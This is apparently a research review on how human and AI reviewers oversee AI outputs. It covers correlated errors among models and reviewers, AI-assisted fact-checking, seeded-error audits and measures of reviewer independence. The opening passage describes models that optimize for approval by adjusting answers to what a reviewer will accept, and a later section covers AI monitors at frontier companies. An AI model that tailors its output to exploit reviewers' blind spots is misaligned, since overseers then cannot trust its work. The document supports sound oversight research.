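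The graders in that work are automated, so it doesn't measure how often models mislead human reviewers. It does suggest that the problem can go beyond errors that earlier reviewers missed. If a model only keeps those errors, it will make the same ones for everybody, and a new reviewer with different knowledge may catch them. But a model that optimizes for approval could adjust its answers to what it predicts the new reviewer will accept.

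## Human reviewers who get help from a second AI

A reviewer who can't judge a model's output alone can get help from a second model. The second model might criticize the output, search for evidence about it or give a verdict, and the reviewer then decides whether to approve the output. A reviewer who questions only the model being judged has only that model's answers to rely on. A second model can add new evidence if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

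Suppose a reviewer knows nothing about the subject and approves whatever the second model approves. The first model is right 90% of the time, and the second approves 95% of the first model's correct outputs. If the second model approves 20% of the wrong ones, an approved output has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, down from 10% without the review. If it approves 70% of the wrong ones, because both models learned from much the same text, the chance falls only to 7.6%. The reviewer behaves identically in both cases and can't tell which case applies without knowing some of the right answers.

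### Fact-checkers with an AI assistant

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested several kinds of AI help on a realistic reviewing task. Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The dataset had 1,918 sentences, each with a trusted label from high-quality raters.

The AI assistant split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict.

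The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual raters working without it judged 75.1% correctly, and their majority verdicts were correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority. Using the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the assistant's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

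They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with no help.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, up from 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0%, compared with 61.5%) |
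| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of these, with confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest help was the most useful when the assistant was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so it didn't clearly improve accuracy overall, but search results with quotations did. Raters who had these results, but hadn't seen the assistant's verdicts, agreed with at least 79.3% of its right verdicts and at most 36% of its wrong ones. Their agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least 2.2, compared with about 1.9 for raters without help.

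The quotations came word for word from web pages, so raters could draw their own conclusions from something the assistant hadn't written. The skin specialists described earlier also saw quoted passages, but together with the model's answer, and many gave up a correct answer of their own. Quotations can still mislead if the assistant chooses them badly. Jain and colleagues don't show how raters cope with bad evidence, because they sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, and an assistant can find good evidence and still reach a wrong verdict.

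When a larger group of raters judged the uncertain sentences with the quotations, their majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Combining their majority verdicts with the assistant's gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer helped these practiced raters, and showing them the full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

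This way of dividing the work needs people who are right where the AI is wrong, and a way to find those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested for both on 1,586 questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long texts and detection of deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division would have reached about 78%. But the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

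For the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's right answers, so the help did little to make them better at catching its mistakes.

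### When several AIs agree

People who consult several AIs find it hard to judge how much weight the AIs' agreement deserves. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one or more AIs. The advisers were simple programs called decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by a language model. People did better with three advisers than with one, but no better with five than with three. They relied on the advisers too much when the advisers strongly agreed, and less so when a single adviser disagreed.

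Agreement among those advisers was somewhat informative because the researchers had chosen programs that made different predictions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people also respond to agreement when it is uninformative, for instance when one model has produced both opinions. It cites an experiment in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count. The radiologists who counted the same shadow twice made a similar mistake.

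### Measuring shared mistakes

Since two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much more they agree than chance would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models might each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both will be wrong on 1%. When both are wrong, they will choose the same wrong option by chance a third of the time, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 89%, their similarity is (89 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or 0.41. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

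The CAPA measure counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, whereas an earlier measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement. This makes CAPA more suitable for reviewing, because a second model that reaches a different wrong answer would still reject the first model's. CAPA can also use the probabilities that models give to each option. Observed agreement is then the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

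Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The same researchers had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A person who relied on this judge would have trusted the worse model more. These results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues note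 that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a four-option question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even when they came from different companies.

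The trend also appears in much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always erred together. By a standard formula, the three together provide as much statistical information as about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). A reviewer who gets the same verdict from all three therefore has much less support for it than three independent judges would provide.

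Errors in the benchmarks could explain part of this trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that finds the true answer appears to make the same mistake. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so such questions account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the official answers hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so the test doesn't rule out a larger effect on judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

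AI models probably also share real blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same base architecture shared more errors even after adjusting for accuracy, which wrong official answers alone wouldn't explain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors also correlated with those of a different kind of AI judge, and that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one such judge. Some of these apparent errors may again reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

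### When a different model helps

Models that share many errors don't share all of them, so a reviewer can use their disagreements to decide what to check. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model read the first model's answer and calculate the probability of each word or word fragment. The answer is more likely to be wrong if the second model assigns it a low probability. A variant measures how uncertain the second model is at each point in the answer.

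The table shows how often each signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | First model's own uncertainty | Better of the two signals from a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 59.5% | 72.7% |
| Trivia, with a text to consult | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Trivia, without a text | 77.9% | 75.0% |
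| School mathematics | 58.4% | 62.3% |

The second model was most useful on the multiple-choice questions, where the first was often wrong but confident. On those questions, models of similar size from different families worked about as well as much stronger ones. On trivia with a text to consult, a stronger second model helped, because one of similar ability might lack the same facts. In one such pair with nearly equal accuracy, the signal from word probabilities scored only 42%, worse than guessing. All the models were small (at most about 8 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

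A simpler check did much better on the mathematics problems, scoring about 90%. The second model solved each problem itself, and the researchers compared the two answers. This takes more computing, but it resembles asking a human reviewer for an unaided judgment.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four ways a reviewing model can be independent: in context (it hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work), in time (it doesn't remember earlier reviews of the same work), in role (it isn't subordinate to the author) and in model (it is a different model). Song tested these in 900 review sessions, using 30 Korean texts and programs by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors.

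Starting a fresh session did not clearly improve Claude's reviews. They scored 28.6 out of 100 in a fresh session and 27.1 in the original one, on a measure that rewards finding planted errors and penalizes other findings. A repeated review in the same session scored 21.7, significantly worse than a fresh one. The experiment couldn't isolate the effects of context or role, because the conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request. In an earlier pilot by Song, models that could see previous models' conclusions confirmed them.

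Changing the model had a clearer benefit when Song combined two reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But on the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work.

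The mixed pair wasn't fully independent either. Claude's review found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 found by both. Independent reviews would have shared about 24. The pair's 56.7% was also the best result among the mixed pairs Song tried. The lowest was 44.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. The program that counted the matches may have undercounted Claude's, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

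Fewer than a third of the findings in either kind of review matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real problems, but a person who received the reviews would have to check them, and the severity labels were a poor guide to which findings deserved attention first.

### What a test or a proof adds

Zietsman (2026) argues that using different models makes their errors less correlated but doesn't supply anything outside the models to check against. If nobody has written down what a program should do, a reviewing model can only compare the code with what the model learned in training and with what the code seems meant to do, so it can't detect that the code breaks a company rule that was never published.

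Zietsman's remedy is an executable specification, a set of required behaviors that a computer can test automatically. For example, if a list of 10 items shows five per page, the second page must show items 6 to 10. The test fails if the program returns anything else, however convincing the code looks to a person or a model. The test runs again whenever somebody changes the code, including when a change accidentally removes a safeguard.

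In three small experiments, Zietsman planted bugs in short programs and had models review each program five times without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. Bugs that broke the conventions of a specialist field were harder to find. One program interpolated interest rates in a way that bond traders don't use, and Claude missed the bug in all five reviews. Another broke a rule about which medical codes can describe a patient's main diagnosis, and four AI reviewers missed it in all 20 attempts.

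The tests caught every bug, which was guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them for those bugs. Ordinary tests would miss some. The experiments are more useful for showing what the AI reviewers didn't know. In an early run, comments in the code stated the relevant conventions, and Zietsman realized that Claude was checking the code against them. An AI reviewer can be useful when it has a written rule to consult, even if it didn't know the rule before.

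Zietsman swapped the required fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft in a program that calculates them. Claude missed the error in all five reviews and gave the swapped figures as the official rule. Gemini caught it every time. A different model can therefore add facts that the first one lacks, as Gemini evidently did. But a person who saw the two reviews would learn only that the models disagreed, and would need the aviation rules to find out which was right.

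A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input, not just the cases somebody thought to test. A proof-checking program verifies each step mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether the model that found the proof has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. The human reviewer still has to understand what was proved, but doesn't have to follow the proof itself.

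### What is left for the person to check

A specification for a sorting program might require only that the numbers in its output never decrease. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. A reviewer might notice this omission immediately by trying the specification on a list of three numbers, but would miss it by reading only the words "proved correct".

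Most specifications are harder to judge because they depend on what people want. Zietsman points out that experts disagree, business rules change, and a program can meet its specification exactly without doing what its users need. Automated checks will then pass a program that does the wrong thing. Finding such mistakes takes information from outside the project, such as watching people use the program or asking the staff who apply a rule how they handle exceptions.

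The models' mistakes can also get into the specification. Zietsman cites research in which tests written by language models focused on the kinds of errors models make and neglected errors typical of human programmers. If one model writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both, and the code will pass the tests.

Companies still have good reason to let AI draft specifications. In a study at BMW that Zietsman describes, a system turned written requests for an app into test scenarios in under five minutes, and staff reported that this often saved a full day of developer work per feature. Staff then review scenarios instead of writing them, which exposes them to the model's version of what the app should do. They can protect their own judgment by working out a few expected results from the original request before they open the draft. If the draft omits one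 of those cases or gives a different result, they can raise it with the person who made the request.

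## How to measure a reviewer's independence

When reviewers write down their own answer before seeing the model's, the record shows what they would have said alone. Ordinary review logs don't include this. They show how often a reviewer approved the model's output, but a careful reviewer of a good model can approve as often as someone who approves by habit.

### Why agreement can't settle it

Suppose a model sorts insurance claims into "pay" and "refuse". Half of the claims should be paid, and the model is right 90% of the time. Ines reads every claim without seeing the model's answer. She is also right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the model's. Tom doesn't read the claims. He repeats the model's answer on 82% of them, picked at random, and gives the opposite answer on the rest.

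| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Chance that the model is right when they agree with it | 98.8% | 90% |
| Chance that the model is right when they disagree with it | 50% | 90% |

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two judges. It uses the same formula as the measure of similarity between AI models in the previous section, except that chance agreement is how often the two judges would match if each answered at random in their usual proportions. Chance agreement here is 50%, so both reviewers score (0.82 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.64. Kappa corrects for how often each judge says "pay" but not for how often each is right. The similarity measure does correct for accuracy, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers.

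Researchers sometimes validate an AI reviewer by measuring its agreement with people. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI and a panel of three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged whether 40 analyses contained major errors. The AI matched the panel's majority on 28. This suggests that the AI applied the criteria roughly as people do, but it doesn't show how many of the 28 shared verdicts were right. Similarly, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) says that comparing several judges can raise confidence in a finding but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less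 than one.

### Three samples

To find out where a reviewer's judgments come from, an organization needs three kinds of data about the same person.

1. The reviewer judges a random sample of real cases without seeing the model's answers.
2. The reviewer judges another random sample from the same period in the usual way, with the model's answers in view.
3. Somebody places seeded errors (known wrong outputs) among the outputs in ordinary review, and removes them again before anyone acts on them.

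For the first two samples, another person has to establish the right answers. That person shouldn't know what the model or the reviewer said, and should have better evidence than they had, such as a phone call to the claimant. An expert who only rereads the same file may repeat the model's or the reviewer's mistakes.

The unaided sample shows how closely the reviewer's answers are linked to the model's before the reviewer sees them. Among claims that should be paid, an evaluator can compare how often the reviewer is right when the model is right and when it is wrong, then do the same for claims that should be refused. If the model's mistakes make no difference to the reviewer's accuracy, the two are conditionally independent. If the reviewer does worse where the model is wrong, the cause must be shared evidence, shared blind spots or selection, because the reviewer hasn't seen the model's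 answer. Final answers can't replace this sample. In the heart-sound experiment, only the participants' first judgments showed that they could still hear what was wrong.

The effect of exposure is the difference in miss rate between the unaided sample and ordinary review. Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the model's answer gives the same wrong answer in 30% of the cases the model gets wrong, but approves 50% of the model's wrong answers when shown them. Seeing the answer has then added 20 percentage points to the miss rate. The organization should assign cases to the two samples at random. If reviewers could choose, they might ask for the model's answer mainly on hard cases, which would have had a higher miss rate anyway.

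An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalyzed readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals, with and without computer support. They warn that common methods can miss cases where the computer makes decisions worse. So it helps to compare the two samples separately for easy and hard cases, and for the model's right and wrong answers.

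### Planting errors

If a model is right 99% of the time, somebody must verify about 10,000 outputs to find 100 wrong ones. Seeding errors supplies 100 at once, and they are known to be wrong from the start, just as the fillers in a police lineup are known to be innocent. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to make a seeded error. The person making it first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then changes a single thing.

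*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct assessments. If every assessment they didn't object to counts as approved, they approved 90% of the correct assessments and 56% of the wrong ones, which gives an approval a likelihood ratio of 1.6.

A reviewer's measured catch rate depends on which errors are planted. The same experts caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper. An audit that plants only visible mistakes, such as wrong figures, will overrate a reviewer who rarely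 notices what is missing.

Seeding one error per case is the safest design, because a glaring error might distract the reviewer from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for this distraction in AI reviewers, using copies of scientific papers with four planted errors each. Detection was 4.9 points lower when another error in the copy was blatant than when it was merely clear, a difference that chance could explain. Because every copy contained four errors, the study couldn't test whether having other errors at all affected detection.

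Too many seeded errors can change how reviewers work, just as the radiologists tested by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues seem to have become quicker to suspect cancer when half of the women had it. So it is better to spread 100 seeded errors over several thousand outputs.

Even rare seeded errors may keep reviewers more alert, which Ghanem considers a good reason to use them. The measured miss rate then applies to a reviewer who knows that tests are coming. If the organization stops seeding errors, reviewers may miss more.

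According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI research and development inside frontier AI companies and pass possible problems on to people. No one has published a test of how well those people detect problems that is comparable to the tests of the monitors.

### How an error escapes

An error escapes if the model makes it and the reviewer then approves it. For each case, let b be the chance that the model gets it wrong, and let t be the chance that the reviewer would approve a wrong answer to it. The chance of an escaped error in that case is b × t. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so across all cases

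chance of an escaped error = (average b × average t) + covariance of b and t

Covariance is the average of (b − average b) × (t − average t). It is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the cases where the model tends to make them.

Suppose that half of an insurer's claims are simple and half are difficult.

| Claims | Model is wrong | Reviewer would miss the error | Error escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
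| Simple | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Difficult | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |
| All | 10% | 20% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 10% × 20%, or 2%. The other 1.2 points are the covariance. The reviewer would miss 20% of the model's errors if they were equally common among simple and difficult claims. But nine in ten of the errors concern difficult claims, so the reviewer misses 32% of all errors.

This happens even if the reviewer never sees the model's answers and the reviewer's and model's errors are independent within each half. It is enough for both to do worse on the same claims. If the reviewer were instead better at difficult claims, missing 35% of errors in simple ones and 5% in difficult ones, the averages would stay the same, but only 0.8% of outputs would be escaped errors, and the covariance would be −1.2 points.

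The formula comes from research on software. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping that two versions will rarely fail together. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee asked when two such programs fail independently. For each input, they considered the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with a probability equal to the square of that share. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the square of the average share plus the variance of the share. The programs therefore fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input that can occur to be equally hard.

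The variance in failure rate across inputs can matter far more than the average. Suppose each input in a hard 1% causes a tenth of all programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs chosen at random would fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

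Variance can't be negative, so two programs drawn from the same population can do no better than if they failed independently. A model and a reviewer come from different populations, so their covariance can be negative, for example when a doctor knows the most about the patients whose records contain the least information. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the covariance formula to a radiologist and a program that marks suspicious features on mammograms. It notes that the program could be very useful if it were good at detecting the cancers people find hardest to detect, even if it were much worse at most others.

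### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of the independence assumption in 1984. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had students at two American universities write programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. All 27 programs passed 200 random test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million more.

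Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But 1,255 tests made at least two programs fail, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. Two of those tests each made eight programs fail.

Several students had made the same mistake in reasoning. They hadn't copied from one another, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do when the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. One program failed 37 times for this reason, and each time another program with the same fault failed too.

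Two earlier experiments couldn't have detected cases where both programs gave the same wrong output, because the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever the programs agreed. Knight and Leveson instead compared the outputs with those of a separate program that had already run on several million test cases. An organization makes the same assumption as the earlier researchers if it counts an answer as correct whenever a reviewer agrees with the model.

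*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. These shared failures often occurred where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Even so, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 224 other problems, votes among five AI-written programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought.

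### The coincident-failure ratio

In July 2026 Ghanem proposed a single number for this kind of dependence, the coincident-failure ratio:

share of outputs that are wrong and approved ÷ (share of outputs that are wrong × share of seeded errors missed)

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, that 6% of all outputs are wrong and get past the reviewer, and that the reviewer misses 20% of seeded errors, which come from elsewhere. The ratio is 0.06 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or 3, so the reviewer misses the model's own errors three times as often as seeded errors (60% versus 20%). A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio below 1 means the reviewer is better at catching this model's errors than other errors.

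A bad reviewer may get a better score than a good one. Someone who misses 95% of all errors, whatever their source, scores 0.095 ÷ (0.10 × 0.95), which is a ratio of 1. The reviewer's miss rate also limits how high the ratio can go. A reviewer who misses half of the seeded errors can't score above 2, since nobody can miss more than all of the model's errors.

The result also depends on how hard the seeded errors are to spot. In a test by Beck and colleagues, people checking figures from company reports missed 18% of wrong digits and 69% of errors about the rules for counting emissions. If an auditor seeds only wrong digits and the model's errors are mostly about the rules, the ratio will be close to 3.8, even if the same people would miss rule errors just as often when someone else made them.

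Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. If an auditor matches the seeded errors to the model's own errors in every respect that makes them hard to detect, the ratio will be near 1 no matter how many blind spots the reviewer and the model share. The ratio measures dependence relative to a particular set of seeded errors.

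The reviewer's miss rate on the model's real errors is enough for deciding how far to trust an approval. The ratio is more useful for deciding what to change. If it is high overall but near 1 for each kind of error, the model tends to make the kinds of mistakes that the reviewer is worst at catching, so training the reviewer or using a specialist might help. If it is also high within one kind, the reviewer and the model may share a more specific source of error, such as a misleading textbook, and a reviewer with a different background might do better.

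### Does the reviewer know something the model doesn't?

A reviewer can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalize 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The physicians could use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure.

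The physicians' decisions looked poor when judged as predictions. They hospitalized 86% of the patients, but only about 42% needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or had to return after being sent home. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that hospitalized everyone with a score above 1. The rule would have hospitalized 98% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the physicians hospitalized 99%.

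Alur and colleagues tested whether the physicians knew anything beyond the nine facts by pairing patients for whom all nine were identical. They then considered what would happen if the two patients in a pair swapped decisions. If the physicians were using only the nine facts, with some random variation, a swap should improve the decisions as often as it makes them worse.

Most swaps change nothing, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 swaps would have made a difference. In 42 of them, the physicians had hospitalized the patient who turned out to need it and sent the other one home, and in 2 they had done the reverse. A fair coin flipped 44 times would come up heads at least 42 times about once in 18 billion attempts. The physicians evidently used something that the score leaves out, perhaps whether the patient was taking blood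 thinners, so no algorithm that uses only the nine facts could fully replace their judgment.

However, the decisions may have influenced the outcomes. Urgent treatment in the hospital counted as a bad outcome, and only patients who were there could receive it, so hospitalizing someone made that outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues reply that other specialists usually chose the treatment, and that they also counted patients who were sent home and came back. That reduces the problem, but the decision to send a patient home might still look correct if the patient was then treated somewhere else.

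The same method can test a reviewer's unaided judgments. An auditor would pair cases for which the model gave the same answer with the same confidence, then check whether the reviewer's judgments distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The method also works for X-rays or long texts, where no two inputs are identical. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, to test whether their choice of which students to help reflects information beyond the administrative data.

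Passing the test shows that a reviewer adds information, but not how much that information is worth. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure its worth by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how reliable every source is. The value of the reviewer's judgment is how much better this person could do by adding it to the model's answer than by using the model's answer alone.

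Suppose that using a wrong output costs $100, discarding a correct one costs $20, and the model is right 90% of the time. Without a reviewer, the best policy is to use every output, which costs $10 per output on average. The table shows three reviewers who each approve 95% of correct outputs.

| Miss rate | Average cost if the company always obeys the reviewer | Average cost if it makes the best use of the reviewer | Value of the reviewer's judgment |
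|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.90 | $2.90 | $7.10 |
| 80% | $8.90 | $8.90 | $1.10 |
| 95% | $10.40 | $10.00 | $0 |

A company would do best to ignore the last reviewer, because following their judgments saves an average of 50 cents per output by catching errors but loses 90 cents by discarding correct outputs.

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to an experiment in which people and an AI judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the information value available from all sources, and people's own decisions provided about 15%. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions provided only about 30%, so they left out most of the information in those predictions. In a second example, radiologists' reports and each of five AI models contained information the other lacked. The researchers checked both against blood tests for heart problems, so they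 didn't have to treat other radiologists' opinions as the truth.

The measure can also help an organization choose a model. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate AIs. One used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret, and the other used only features that people understood. The first AI reduced people's errors slightly more, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the researchers also highlighted which features gave people new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 percentage points. The researchers had built the difference between the AIs into the task, so the study shows that the idea can work, but not how often real models differ in this way.

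### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures require knowing the true answer for at least some cases. When it is unavailable, statisticians sometimes use a latent class model, which treats the true answers as hidden and estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The usual version assumes that the judges are independent given the true answer, which is what an audit of a reviewer is meant to test.

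Return to the insurance claims, and suppose that Tom now copies every answer from the model. The model, Tom and Ines are each right 90% of the time. Tom agrees with the model on 100% of the claims, and Ines agrees with each of them on 82%. For independent judges answering a yes-or-no question with equally common answers,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × first judge's accuracy − 1) × (2 × second judge's accuracy − 1)

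The left-hand side is 1 for the model and Tom, and 0.64 for Ines paired with either of them. The only sensible solution is that the model and Tom are always right and Ines is right 82% of the time. The method therefore counts copying as accuracy and gives Ines, the only independent reviewer, the lowest score.

Adding a judge doesn't necessarily reveal whether it is wrong to assume that judges err independently. With two judges and a yes-or-no question, the data provide three independent numbers, but a model that makes this assumption has five unknowns: how often the true answer is "yes", and each judge's accuracy when it is "yes" and when it is "no". With three judges, there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, so the equations can have a solution, but no data are left to test the assumption. More judges allow some tests, though different assumptions about dependence can fit the data about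 equally well and still imply different error rates.

*JABER* (2026) presents a method for checking labels from people and AIs that doesn't assume agreement means correctness. The method jointly estimates whether the current label is right and whether the judges share a lasting bias, and it revises both estimates as new judgments arrive. This is a better way to treat agreement, but to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias, an organization still needs evidence that would look different in each case, such as a judgment from someone with access to other facts.

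An organization can measure how much seeing the model's answers changes a reviewer's judgments without knowing the right answers. If a reviewer agrees with the model on 85% of cases in the unaided sample and 97% in ordinary review, seeing the model's answers has changed about 12% of the reviewer's judgments, or more if some changes went the other way. The organization can't tell from these figures whether the changes were improvements. To find out, it can verify a few hundred randomly chosen cases, including some on which the reviewer and the model agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss every mistake they share.

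### How many cases are enough?

A reviewer who agrees with an expert on 40 cases out of 40 could still have a long-run disagreement rate of about one case in 14. If the true rate were 7.2%, the chance of 40 agreements in a row would be 0.928^40, or about 5%.

For the miss rate, only wrong outputs count. The table shows what a given number of them can establish with 95% confidence.

| Wrong outputs reviewed | Highest plausible miss rate if the reviewer catches all of them | Plausible range if the reviewer misses 20% |
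|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 8–42% |
| 40 | 7% | 10–35% |
| 100 | 3% | 13–29% |
| 300 | 1% | 16–25% |

Comparisons need more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that exposure raises the miss rate from 30% to 50%, an auditor needs about 90 wrong outputs in each sample. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the auditor must verify about 900 cases per sample to find them. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 wrong outputs, or 3,500 cases, per sample.

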